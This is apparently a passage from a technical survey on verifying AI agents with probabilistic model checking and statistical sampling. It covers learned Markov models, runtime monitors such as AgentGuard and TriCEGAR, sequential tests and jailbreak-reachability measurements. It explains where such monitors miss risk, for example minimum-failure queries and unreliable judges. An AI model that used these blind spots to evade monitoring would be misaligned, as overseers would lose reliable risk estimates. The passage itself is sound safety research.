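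Algorithms that derive states from longer sequences also have this problem. Cho and colleagues tried k-Tails, which merges histories if the same sequences of k activities can follow them. On the airline customer-service dataset, increasing k from 1 to 2 raised the number of states from 38 to 732 and lowered the share of steps in new traces that the model allowed from 97% to 77%. Predicting the next activity took 3.40 bits per step with RPNI's models, which had hundreds to tens of thousands of states, but only 2.44 bits without any context.

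If the developer does not know what to count, a hidden Markov model may help. In this model, the agent moves between unobserved states, each of which produces the visible activities with certain probabilities. A hidden state could represent something that no variable records, such as a plan the agent has chosen. With ten hidden states and ten activities, the model has about 180 free parameters, compared with 900 for a second-order chain over the same activities. But it would need five hidden states to describe the one-or-five agent exactly, and fitting would have to recover the counter from the data. The usual fitting method can also stop at a suboptimal solution. At runtime, the monitor can only estimate which hidden state the agent is in.

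Cho and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models with as many states as their automata and found similar replay fitness, but fitness hardly depends on whether the probabilities are right. They also note that nobody can tell directly what a hidden state represents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests hidden Markov models for logs that fail its tests, along with semi-Markov models, which learn separately how long an agent stays in each state. A semi-Markov model would describe both retry agents exactly, but it would not help with the refusals because it keeps no record of them once the agent leaves U.

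A developer who already suspects that a rare history matters can stage runs that start there. Starting 275 runs just after a second refusal can provide as many visits to that point as 30,000 ordinary runs. The language model also reads the conversation, so each staged run needs a complete transcript with two refusals as well as a restored database. The transcripts should vary as much as those that occur in actual use.

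## What the model checker computes on a learned model

The meaning of a model checker's result for the agent depends on the query, and some queries that seem conservative describe the agent's best-case behavior.

### Success within a number of steps

For a chain, one matrix answers most questions about how runs end. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the standard formulas. The matrix Q contains the transition probabilities between non-terminal states, and the vector r contains each of these states' probability of moving directly to the outcome of interest. For the database agent, with W first and U second and a semicolon between rows:

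Q = [0.6, 0.1; 0.7, 0]

r = (0.3, 0.2) for finishing, and r = (0, 0.1) for harm

The power Q^t gives the probability that a run is in each non-terminal state after t steps. To finish at step t + 1, a run must be in one of these states after t steps and then move to D. The probabilities of finishing within d steps, one for each starting state, are therefore

R(d) = r + Qr + … + Q^(d−1) r = (I − Q^d) N r, where N = (I − Q)^−1

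and I is the identity matrix. As d grows, Q^d shrinks to zero, so the probability of finishing eventually is N r. Here

N = [3.03, 0.30; 2.12, 1.21]

The entries of N are expected numbers of visits. A run that starts in W visits W 3.03 times on average, counting the start, and U 0.30 times. It therefore finishes with probability 3.03 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.97 and does harm with probability 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. With a step limit, the results from W are:

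| Steps | Finished | Harm | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 2.3% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| no limit | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |

If the developer stopped every run after five steps, the agent would do about a quarter less harm but complete a sixth fewer tasks.

A fitted chain reproduces the observed share of runs that finish eventually, but not necessarily the share that finish within d steps. For the agent that makes either one try or five, the chain with a single retry state gives a 70% probability of at most three tries, but the true probability is 50%. If the log contains complete runs, counting those that finished within d steps is safer than computing the share from the chain.

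If all runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, the eventual success probability also determines two common benchmark scores: pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. For example, ten runs of the database agent would all succeed with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%. But the chain averages over tasks, and some tasks may fail more often than others. If half the tasks never go wrong and the other half go wrong in 6.1% of runs, ten runs of the same task all succeed 77% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such differences between tasks always raise pass^k and lower pass@k for k of at least 2, so a gap between the observed and computed scores can reveal them.

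### Order and deadlines

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, Dantas and colleagues require the probability that an agent accesses data without authenticating first to be below 0.01. In PCTL this is P<0.01 [not authenticated until access]. The model checker sets the probability to 1 in states where the agent accesses data without having authenticated, and to 0 in states where it has authenticated. It then solves the usual equations for the remaining states.

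A deadline that starts at a trigger is harder, because the trigger can occur at any point in a run. One of the traffic rules in ProbGuard requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, once the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues turn the rule into a countdown automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each new state of the chain and updates its own state:

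| Countdown | Labels of the new state | New countdown |
|---|---|---|
| idle | trigger, car not moving | wait(100) |
| wait(i) | car moving | idle |
| wait(i) with i > 0 | car not moving | wait(i − 1) |
| wait(0) | car not moving | violated |
| violated | any | violated |

In all other cases the countdown stays idle. One countdown is enough even if the trigger occurs repeatedly, because the earliest deadline expires first and a single response meets all pending deadlines.

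The model checker works on pairs of a chain state and a countdown state. If the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, s′), the pair moves with the same probability, and the labels of s′ determine the new countdown state. Checking the deadline then means computing a reachability probability, which is the probability that the countdown ever enters "violated".

The automaton that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues define allows one cycle too many. After the trigger it enters wait(100). It reaches wait(0) after 100 cycles without a response, and it still accepts a response there, in cycle 101. For this rule the error is a tenth of a second, but another rule gives the car only two cycles to stop at a red light, and the automaton allows three. Starting the countdown at K − 1 instead of K corrects the error.

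The rule also has to be written carefully. If a pedestrian steps out five seconds after the light turns green, the countdown keeps running, so a car that rightly waits can violate the rule.

The countdown has K + 3 states, or 103 for K = 100. If the chain has 16 states, from the rule's four predicates, there are 1,648 pairs of chain and countdown states. Only about half of them can occur, since the car is never moving while the countdown runs. A single deadline increases the size of the model only in proportion to K, but with several deadlines the countdown sizes multiply. A second rule with K = 200 has a countdown with 203 states, which makes 20,909 combinations of the two countdowns before counting the chain's own states. The developer can avoid this by checking each rule separately, but that does not give the exact probability of breaking at least one of them.

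Model checkers handle arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic similarly, by translating the formula into an automaton and combining the automaton with the model. For a decision process, the computation time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but only polynomially with the size of the model (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*).

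The combined model's accuracy depends on how well the chain reproduces waiting times. Suppose a car always starts exactly 50 cycles after the trigger. If the chain represents the waiting car with a single state, that state's learned self-loop has probability 49/50. The model checker then computes a 13% chance that the car misses the 100-cycle deadline, although the car never misses it.

### The highest and lowest probabilities in a decision process

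Value iteration finds the highest probability of harm without trying every scheduler. It works like the iterative method for chains, but each round uses the action with the highest value in every non-terminal state s:

x(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s′)

The model checker computes the lowest probability by taking the minimum instead of the maximum. For the database agent, the first round sets the value for U to the larger of 0 (ask) and 1/3 (write at once). The value for W is 0 after one round, 3.3% after two, 7.3% after five and 8.2% after ten, converging to the Pmax of 8.3%.

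The model checker can also return the scheduler that achieves the maximum, which here always writes at once. For plain reachability, one fixed choice per state is enough. With a step limit, the best choice can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose we want to maximise the probability that the database agent finishes in time. In U, writing at once succeeds with probability 2/3 (about 67%). With three steps left, asking succeeds with probability 55%, so the best scheduler writes. With four steps left, asking succeeds with probability 69%, so the best scheduler asks. A tight step limit can therefore favour the behaviour that the safety rule is meant to prevent.

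Value iteration usually stops when a round changes the values by less than a small tolerance, but the result can still be wrong by much more than that tolerance. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small decision process with a true maximum of 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both returned 0.7248.

Learned models of agents that stay in one state for a long time are especially prone to this. ProbGuard's driving chains have transition probabilities below 0.00001. If a state has two exits, one safe and one harmful, each with probability 0.00001 per step, the true probability of harm is 50%, but with the same tolerance the iteration stops at about 45%.

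Interval iteration avoids the problem by running a second calculation that starts from 1 and decreases, and it stops only when the two results are close. Quatmann and Katoen's method derives both bounds from the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. After ten steps, it bounds the database chain's eventual probability of harm between 3.00% and 3.26%. PRISM and Storm both offer sound methods, and a developer should select one when checking a safety limit.

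### AgentGuard

Koohestani applied these queries to AI agents in September 2025 with AgentGuard, a proof of concept in Python. The developer adds a logging call that puts each transition into a queue. A background thread reads the queue, updates the counts and estimates the transition probabilities of a decision process. It periodically writes this model in PRISM's input language and passes it to Storm, which checks the properties listed in the configuration file. AgentGuard prints the results and can call a function chosen by the developer when a value crosses a threshold.

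Koohestani demonstrates the idea on RepairAgent, the bug-fixing agent, with three queries:

| Query | Koohestani's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Pmax of success | how likely a fix is |
| Emin, the minimum expected number of cycles to completion | time and cost; very high values suggest a loop |
| Pmax of "never calls write_fix" | the probability that the agent attempts no fix |

The paper shows that the parts can work together, but it contains no quantitative evaluation, such as a comparison of predicted and actual success rates or a measurement of how long the checks take. Koohestani expects that repeatedly rechecking the whole model could require a lot of computation for complex agents.

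A more basic problem is that the queries don't depend on how often the agent makes each choice. As an example of what AgentGuard might learn, Koohestani says that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A decision process leaves these choices open, so the percentages have no effect on Pmax or Emin.

The results can be misleading. In an invented example, the agent reaches a state where it reads another file 95% of the time, which leaves it in the same state, and calls write_fix 5% of the time, which ends the run. The agent takes 20 steps on average to end the run. But Emin is 1, because the fastest scheduler chooses write_fix immediately, so Emin does not show the loop. The maximum probability of never calling write_fix is 1, because another scheduler always chooses to read another file, although the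 agent itself eventually calls write_fix with probability 1.

### Why the minimum failure probability is not conservative

TriCEGAR, the later tool that derives its states from the log, computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Its decision process leaves open which tools the agent selects. Koohestani and colleagues describe the two probabilities as bounds over all ways of selecting tools, which is correct if the model is correct. They say the bounds can serve as "conservative risk indicators" and suggest a warning when the minimum failure probability exceeds a threshold.

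Suppose an agent can do its task with either of two tools and uses each in half of its runs. One tool fails 1% of the time and the other 20%.

| Quantity | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| minimum, always the better tool | 1% |
| actual, each tool half the time | 10.5% |
| maximum, always the worse tool | 20% |

If the developer sets a failure threshold of 5%, a monitor that uses the minimum failure probability raises no alarm, even though the agent fails more than twice as often as the threshold allows. If a task needs ten such calls and fails when any of them fails, the task's minimum failure probability is 9.6%, the actual probability is 67% and the maximum is 89%.

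The maximum success probability doesn't help because, if every run ends in success or failure, it equals 1 minus the minimum failure probability, or 99% for a single call. Both of TriCEGAR's queries then give results for the same lucky selection of tools.

A decision process satisfies a requirement only if the requirement holds under every scheduler, so the model checker has to compare an upper limit on the probability of failure with the maximum probability over all schedulers. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) uses the same rule. If the minimum probability is above the limit, no selection of tools can meet the limit, which is a good reason to stop the run. A minimum below the limit doesn't justify letting the run continue, because some selections may still exceed the limit.

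The minimum can even be 0 because the agent gets nothing done. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tested five small language models on Frozen Lake, a 16-square grid where the player slips on ice and can fall through holes. The game's rules specify the decision process. For every square the player could reach, the researchers asked the language model for a move, with a fixed random seed so the answer was always the same. This turned the decision process into a chain, which they passed to Storm.

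Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) did so with probability 0.18. The fifth language model never fell in, so the minimum for the game is 0, which does not reflect the results of the other four. The fifth model could reach only four squares, so it avoided the water but could not reach the goal, which is at least six moves from the start.

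A developer can rule out such schedulers with a multi-objective query, which optimises one quantity subject to a condition on another. For example, Storm can compute the lowest probability of harm among schedulers that finish with probability at least 0.9.

Estimation errors push the two extremes further apart. Suppose an agent has ten tools that each fail 10% of the time, and the log contains ten uses of each. There is a 99% chance that at least one tool has no recorded failures, which makes the computed minimum 0, and about an even chance that some tool has three or more, which makes the maximum at least 30%. The model checker picks the tools with the most extreme estimates, and with little data those estimates reflect chance more than the tools' actual reliability. The later discussion of shields covers methods that compute with ranges of probabilities instead of single estimates.

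### When to use a chain and when a decision process

A Markov chain is the right model for estimating how often the agent will do harm if it keeps behaving as it did in the log. The chain includes both how the agent tends to act and how its tools behave. A monitor that estimates the current risk of an unmodified agent also needs a chain.

A decision process is appropriate when someone other than the logged agent may make the choices. The maximum is useful if the developer plans to replace the language model or expects an attacker to steer the agent, as long as the tools respond as before. However, if the log contains no call to a deletion tool, the maximum does not include the damage such a call could do.

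The minimum is useful for designing a shield, because a shield can restrict the agent's choices. In the example with two tools, blocking the worse tool would reduce the failure rate from 10.5% to the minimum of 1%. If even the minimum were 40%, the shield would have to stop the run or ask a person for help.

The developer does not have to choose between the models when collecting data, as long as the log records the actions. Let n_s be the number of departures from state s, n_sa the number that used action a, and n_sat the number of those that led to t. Weighting the decision process by the observed choices gives

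Σ_a (n_sa/n_s) × (n_sat/n_sa) = n_st/n_s

which is exactly the estimate for the chain. So one log gives the minimum, the maximum and the figure for the agent's usual behaviour.

The difference can be considerable even when the scheduler is good. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for Storm, analyses a children's game in which the players pick fruit before a raven arrives. The best strategy for winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.773, but the maximum probability of collecting them all under any strategy is 0.912.

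### What a counterexample tells the developer

A counterexample to a limit on a probability is usually a set of paths, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains that infinitely many paths can contribute to the total probability.

The database chain's probability of harm exceeds a limit of 2%. Its most probable path to harm, W U H, has a probability of 1%. Staying in W for one more step gives W W U H, with 0.6%. The next two paths of this kind have 0.36% and 0.22%, so the four together exceed 2% and form a counterexample. The chain only just exceeds a limit of 3%, and a counterexample for that limit needs about 250 paths. Most of them are nearly identical, differing in how long the agent stayed in W. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) describes this problem in general.

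A part of the model is often easier to read than a list of paths. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) discusses critical subsystems, which are fragments of a model that break the limit on their own. The three transitions W to W, W to U, and U to H are enough to break the 2% limit, because they give a harm probability of 2.5%. The developer can see from them that the agent should get write access less often or do less damage with it.

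*Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) explains that a counterexample for a decision process also includes a scheduler. If the limit on harm is 5%, the scheduler that always writes immediately exceeds it with just two paths, which have probabilities of 3.3% and 2%. But the logged agent asks for confirmation 70% of the time and stays below the limit. The counterexample shows what the agent's tools permit, and the developer has to check the log to see whether the agent behaves that way.

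With a learned model, the developer should also check how many recorded events support each transition. In the 66-run log, all the harm came from two events, so reading those two transcripts is probably more informative than analyzing the chain further.

Some transitions have no support in the log. When the developer adds 1 to the count of all eight transitions in the 30-run log without harm, the computed probability of harm is 5.5%. The most probable path to harm is then the direct step from W to H, which no run took. This path has a probability of 1.1%, and the step accounts for more than half of the total probability of harm. The counterexample results from the smoothing, so the remedy is to correct the list of permitted transitions, not the agent.

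## Statistical model checking and other ways to avoid learning from traces

A developer who only wants to know how often the agent does harm doesn't need a Markov chain. Statistical model checking runs the system many times, checks each run against the property and uses the results to make a statistical inference about the probability that a run satisfies it. Existing tools usually sample runs from an executable model, but a developer can also sample them from the agent in a sandbox.

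For each run of the database agent, the developer restores the database, draws a task, lets the agent finish and checks whether it overwrote anything it should have left alone. If two of 66 runs did harm, the estimated risk is 3.0%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.4% to 10.5%. If none of about 3,000 runs did harm, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%.

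### What the runs have to satisfy

These conclusions require independent runs from the same distribution, but not the Markov property, so the agent's next action can depend on its whole transcript or on a plan that no variable records. Sampling therefore works for both retry agents, whose behaviour was misrepresented by a chain with a single retry state. According to *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of the field, the method applies to any stochastic system for which the property has a well-defined probability.

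The overview excludes systems with unresolved choices. A running agent makes its own choices, so it is not excluded, but the result then applies only to that agent. Sampling other schedulers one at a time gives only a statistical lower bound on the maximum probability of harm, because the sample may miss a worse scheduler (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, 2024).

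The runs may not be independent. If the agent saves notes that it reads in later runs, one bad note can cause harm in many of them, and 3,000 runs then provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would.

A person or a program also has to judge whether each run was harmful. Suppose a language model does this, missing a fifth of the harmful runs and flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would report harm in 3.4% of the database agent's runs, which is close to the true rate. But it would also report harm in 1% of a perfectly safe agent's runs, so no number of runs could show that the risk is below 0.001. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) treats the agent and its judge as one random process. The statistics are then valid, but they describe the judge's verdicts rather than the harm itself.

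### Stopping early with Wald's test

A developer who only needs to know whether the risk is acceptable can often stop sooner. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares an acceptable risk with one that is too high. If the limit is 5%, the developer might choose 3% and 8%.

After every run, the developer divides the probability of the results so far if the risk is 8% by their probability if it is 3%. The ratio starts at 1. A harmless run multiplies it by 0.92/0.97, or 0.948, and a harmful run multiplies it by 0.08/0.03, or 2.67. For an error rate of about 5% in each direction, the developer rejects the agent once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts it once the ratio falls to 1/19.

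If no run is harmful, the test accepts the agent after 56 runs, and each harmful run adds about 20 to that number. It rejects the agent if four of the first 22 runs are harmful. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 120 runs on average if the true risk is 3% and about 90 if it is 8%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs just over 200. The sequential test takes longest, about 170 runs on average, when the risk is close to 5%.

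Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an agent has become worse after a change to its instructions, tools or language model. In the paper's example, the agent should pass 90% of the time, and the test should detect a fall to 80%. The error rates are 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed declines. Bhardwaj gives 109 runs for a fixed-size test and, for the sequential test, an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has declined. The figure of 34 is too low, because Wald's formulas give about 54 runs in both cases. A fixed-size test with the same pass rates and error rates needs about 100 runs, so the sequential test saves nearly half of them on average.

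In experiments with five language models and three tasks, Bhardwaj found that the sequential test used 78% fewer runs. A reduction this large is plausible when the agent is much better than required, since an agent that always passes needs only 20 runs in the example above.

Some ways of stopping early are invalid. Budde and colleagues warn against computing an interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the width depends on the results so far. Adding runs until the interval lies entirely on the safe side of the limit is just as risky. A developer who checks a 95% interval after every run and keeps adding runs indefinitely will eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. Developers could easily make this mistake with Bhardwaj's other test, which returns "inconclusive" when the interval contains the required pass rate. The paper illustrates the test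 with an agent that passes 90% of its runs after 50, 100 and 200 runs, but meets a requirement of 85% only at 200.

That test also uses the Wilson interval, which Budde and colleagues list as unsound because it can miss the true value too often. Suppose the limit on harm is 0.001 and the developer plans 150 runs. A single harmful run then puts the whole 95% Wilson interval above the limit. An agent whose risk is exactly 0.001 has a 14% chance of at least one harmful run, so it fails far more often than the nominal 5%. Here the error is on the side of caution, but using the Clopper-Pearson interval avoids it.

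Wald's test needs two fixed values, and *Many Steps into One* (2026) examines what happens when one of them is an estimate. The paper uses sequential tests to decide whether an agent may replace several steps of reasoning with one stored shortcut, by comparing the shortcut's success rate with the agent's usual one. If the usual rate is estimated from a few runs and the estimate is too low, the test can eventually approve a shortcut that is not good enough, however small the test's nominal error rate. The paper finds that this happens mainly with shortcuts just below the required standard. A developer has the same problem when comparing a new version of an agent with a rough estimate of the old version's success rate.

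### Runs that do not end and harm that is rare

"Harm eventually" is difficult to check on an unfinished run, since harm may still come. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that watches each run and stops it once it has very probably entered a group of states it cannot leave. The method needs only the smallest transition probability in the chain. For example, if an agent keeps waiting for a reply and any way out has a probability of at least 0.001 per step, 2,995 steps of waiting give 95% confidence that there is no way out. But nobody knows the smallest transition probability of an agent built on a language model, and the method also assumes that each step of waiting is like the last, so it again relies on the Markov property.

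A step limit is more practical. After ten steps, 2.9% of the database agent's runs have done harm and 2.8% are still going, so the eventual risk is between 2.9% and 5.7%. A developer who estimates these percentages from a sample of runs also has to allow for sampling error in both.

Rare harm is a bigger problem because most runs provide almost no information about it. Brázdil and colleagues mention two remedies, importance sampling and importance splitting. Importance sampling makes rare choices more frequent, then weights each result by its original probability divided by its changed probability. For a language model, this ratio is the product of the ratios for every word fragment whose probability changed. This product can become extremely large or small over a long run, so a few runs may dominate the estimate.

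Importance splitting suits agents better. Suppose an agent gets write access in 1% of runs and does harm in 5% of those, so the overall risk is 0.0005. On average, 3,000 runs will include 1.5 harmful ones and 30 in which the agent gets write access. The developer can save the transcript and the sandbox when the agent gets access in each of these 30 runs, then continue from each saved state 20 times. The agent will do harm in about 30 of the 600 continuations, which gives an estimate of 30/3,000 × 30/600 = 0.0005.

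Every continuation starts from a history that really occurred, so this estimate, unlike one based on staged visits, does not depend on the Markov property. But continuations that share a history are not independent, so the developer can't treat all 600 as separate runs when calculating an interval. Running more continuations from each history can't make up for having only 30 histories.

### Sampling language models since 2025

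*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker, to a simulated population in which a language model controls one member. The property is the average share of contented members at each of 60 steps. Twenty runs were enough for 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1, and the results looked the same as without the language model. But the 20 runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At that speed, 3,000 runs one after another would take more than 15 days.

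Other papers apply similar statistics to single responses or to the steps within a run. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeatedly samples responses to a prompt and treats each as an independent trial with some probability of failure. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test during a single agent run. After each step, it uses the scores so far to predict whether the final answer will be wrong, and the developer sets the maximum false alarm rate. The test can stop a bad run early, but it does not estimate how often bad runs occur.

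### The 2016 comparison of learning and sampling

In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang and colleagues compared learned chains with direct sampling on systems whose true probabilities they could compute. Most were standard examples distributed with PRISM, and others were randomly generated Markov chains.

The first of their two learning methods was AAlergia, Mao and colleagues' version of Alergia. Its search for the setting with the best Bayesian information criterion assumes that the score has a single peak, but they found that the score could rise and fall repeatedly. They therefore developed a second method, a genetic algorithm that generates many ways of grouping the nodes of the prefix tree, combines and alters the best ones, and keeps those with the best scores.

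Each method had between 30 seconds and 30 minutes to run. The researchers measured relative error, which is the difference between the estimated and true probabilities divided by the true probability. The genetic algorithm usually did better than AAlergia, but sampling was "significantly more accurate" than both.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| random chains with eight states | learned chains were accurate |
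| larger systems, such as a fault-tolerant circuit | learned chains could be far from the true probability |
| leader-election protocol | the true probability jumped as the number of rounds increased, but the learned chain gave a smooth curve; sampling followed the jumps |
| message-retransmission protocol | the event was so rare that learned chains gave 0; sampling was ineffective too |
| contract-signing protocol | learning took days on the raw traces and seconds after the researchers applied an abstraction |

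For some systems, the learned probability also fluctuated as the amount of data grew. A developer who did not know the true probability could not have told which result to trust.

The researchers also studied simulated gene networks and a real water treatment plant, where they considered repeated sampling infeasible and learned from one long recording. For three of the plant's sensors, the learned chains gave the next reading an average probability of 0.97 to 0.99 on data from another day. But these readings changed slowly, so predicting little change would probably have worked well too.

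The equal-time comparison favours sampling more than it would for an agent. A simulator produces runs very quickly, so sampling could use many more of them in 30 minutes than learning could. With an agent, producing the runs takes most of the time, and fitting a small chain takes seconds. A fair comparison would give both methods the same runs. Both would then give the same estimate for the probability of harm from the start, because a chain fitted without smoothing to complete runs exactly reproduces the observed share of runs that reach harm. For properties with a limit on steps or rounds, the chain can still be wrong where a direct count is right, as in the leader-election protocol.

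### When a learned chain is still useful

A developer can check many properties on the same set of recorded runs, so this is not an advantage unique to a learned chain. Estimating 20 probabilities to within 0.1, with 95% confidence overall, takes 335 runs if each estimate is allowed a twentieth of the 5% chance of error. Estimating one probability takes 185 runs, while the all-properties theorem requires roughly 9,000 for the database chain. The developer does have to list the 20 properties before looking at the results.

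A chain has a clearer advantage for estimating the risk from the middle of a run. Suppose a state appears in only three runs, and in each one the agent then returned to W and finished safely. A direct count gives a risk of 0 out of 3. The chain uses every recorded visit to W and gives 3.0%. This estimate is more informative if the agent behaves as usual after returning to W, but misleading if it doesn't.

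The developer can also use the chain to predict the effect of a change without running the agent again. If the database agent asked for confirmation 90% of the time instead of 70%, its risk would fall from 3.0% to 1.1%. This calculation assumes that users and tools respond as before, but users who see more requests may approve them without reading them.

To use a Markov chain, the developer has to choose states, test whether they leave out relevant history, and decide how to handle transitions that never occurred. It therefore makes sense to estimate the overall risk by sampling and use a chain only for other questions. The developer can also test the chain against new runs, for instance by comparing the share that ever obtain write access with the chain's prediction.

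### Querying a language model in every state

If the environment is simple enough to specify, a developer can build a chain without recording any runs, as Gross and colleagues did for the frozen lake. Their program queries the language model for an action in the initial state, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It therefore builds only the states that the language model's choices can reach.

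They also tested a taxi that must not run out of fuel and a trader who must not lose all their money and shares. The taxi's prompt gave its position, its fuel level and the location of the petrol station.

| Decision-maker | Taxi runs out of fuel | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | no result after five hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0 |
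| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 |

These are very small language models, so the results reveal little about current agents. One of the zeros is also doubtful, because DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers in a taxi chain of only six states. The program can replace such answers with a default action, so some of the taxi's safety may be due to the program.

The query method is efficient when it applies. For Llama's trader, it needed at most one query for each of 691 states and took 678 seconds. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the same probability to within 0.01 by sampling would take 18,445 complete runs. The query method also has no sampling error.

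But the chain is exact only because the fixed random seed made the language model's answers repeatable, and a deployed model usually samples its answers. Sampling can change the results considerably. Gross and Spieker's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares chains that follow only a policy's most likely action with chains that weight every action by its probability. In a climbing game, the probability of an eventual collision was 0 when the chain followed only the most likely action and 1 when it included every action. A small chance of a bad move at every step can produce this difference in a long game. In two other games, both methods gave the same collision or success probabilities.

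To include random choices, the program would need the language model's probability for each action. Ollama, which Gross and colleagues used to run the models, did not provide these probabilities. The program could instead query the model 100 times in every state, but that would take 69,100 queries for Llama's trader and reintroduce estimation error.

The method also requires an agent without memory, because each prompt describes only the current state. An agent that reads its own transcript can act differently on its second visit to a state. Including the transcript in the state would make the chain far too large. To apply the method to the database agent, someone would also first have to specify how users reply.

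### Building a chain from token probabilities

The language model itself supplies the transition probabilities for a single response, but the full tree of possible responses is far too large to build. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses a small part of this tree to measure how likely a model is to produce harmful text when its most likely response is a refusal.

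They limit the tree with the bounding method of *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. At each point they keep the most likely tokens (word fragments) until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two. They stop after eight tokens, which leaves at most 256 continuations. All discarded probability goes to a terminal state labelled "unknown". Another language model judges which continuations are harmful, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those continuations.

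They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark. When they always took the most likely next token, all four refused every request. The average probability of reaching harmful text nevertheless differed widely:

| Model | Harmful reachability |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.004 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.211 |

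The researchers also sampled 100 complete responses to each of 540 prompts per model and had a separate classifier judge them. Prompts with higher computed probabilities tended to produce harmful responses more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The computed values are therefore useful for ranking prompts, but they aren't accurate estimates of how often a full response is harmful.

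One reason is that much of the probability can end up in the "unknown" state. If the two most likely tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, the tree covers only 43% after eight steps. The computed figure is then a lower bound, and the upper bound is 57 percentage points higher. Eight tokens are also only a few words, so the judge often has to guess how the response will continue. An agent's run has thousands of tokens with tool replies in between, which this tree cannot cover.

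### Bounding a violation without assuming independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) presents a verifier that computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent's next proposed tool call violates a policy, given the calls it has already made. The verifier does not model the agent's behaviour. The uncertainty is about facts, such as whether a file contains personal data, rather than about what the agent will do later.

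In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and is about to send the merged file to an outside company. A classifier gives A a 90% chance and B a 20% chance of being sensitive, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Sending the merged file would leak data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

If the three events are independent, the second route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the redaction may fail because A contains an unusual kind of sensitive data. In the worst case, every failure happens when A is sensitive and B is not. The second route then has probability 10% and does not overlap with the first, so the total is 30%. A monitor that blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more would allow this call if it assumed independence.

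Finding the exact worst case means solving a linear program with a variable for every combination of true and false facts, which is more than a billion variables for thirty facts. The verifier therefore keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, and solves a smaller problem, a semidefinite program. Its answer can be higher than the exact worst case but never lower.

The researchers tested it on 197 command-line tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. On average, a check took 0.22 seconds on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench. They counted a call as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and measured the share of violations that each method blocked. For Intercode they tried two versions of a simulation that assumes independence, because each input probability was a range:

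| Risk threshold | Semidefinite program | Independence, random value from each range | Independence, upper end of each range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 64% | 94% |

Most of the shortfall in the third column therefore comes from using random values within the ranges. Independence alone accounts for 4% to 17% of the violations. The comparison measures agreement with a worst-case calculation, not protection against real leaks. The researchers generated the input ranges at random, added a data transfer to the end of each Intercode task, and excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow.

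Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If sensitive files tend to occur together, merging them adds less risk than this assumption implies. When the researchers specified that all files were positively correlated, only 61% of the calls that the simulation blocked at a threshold of 0.2 were violations. The figure was 98% for the verifier, which can take known correlations into account.

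Without such knowledge, the bound becomes useless on long runs. If an agent merges ten files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 50%, compared with 40% under independence. With 20 files it is 100%, so the monitor has to block the transfer or ask a person.

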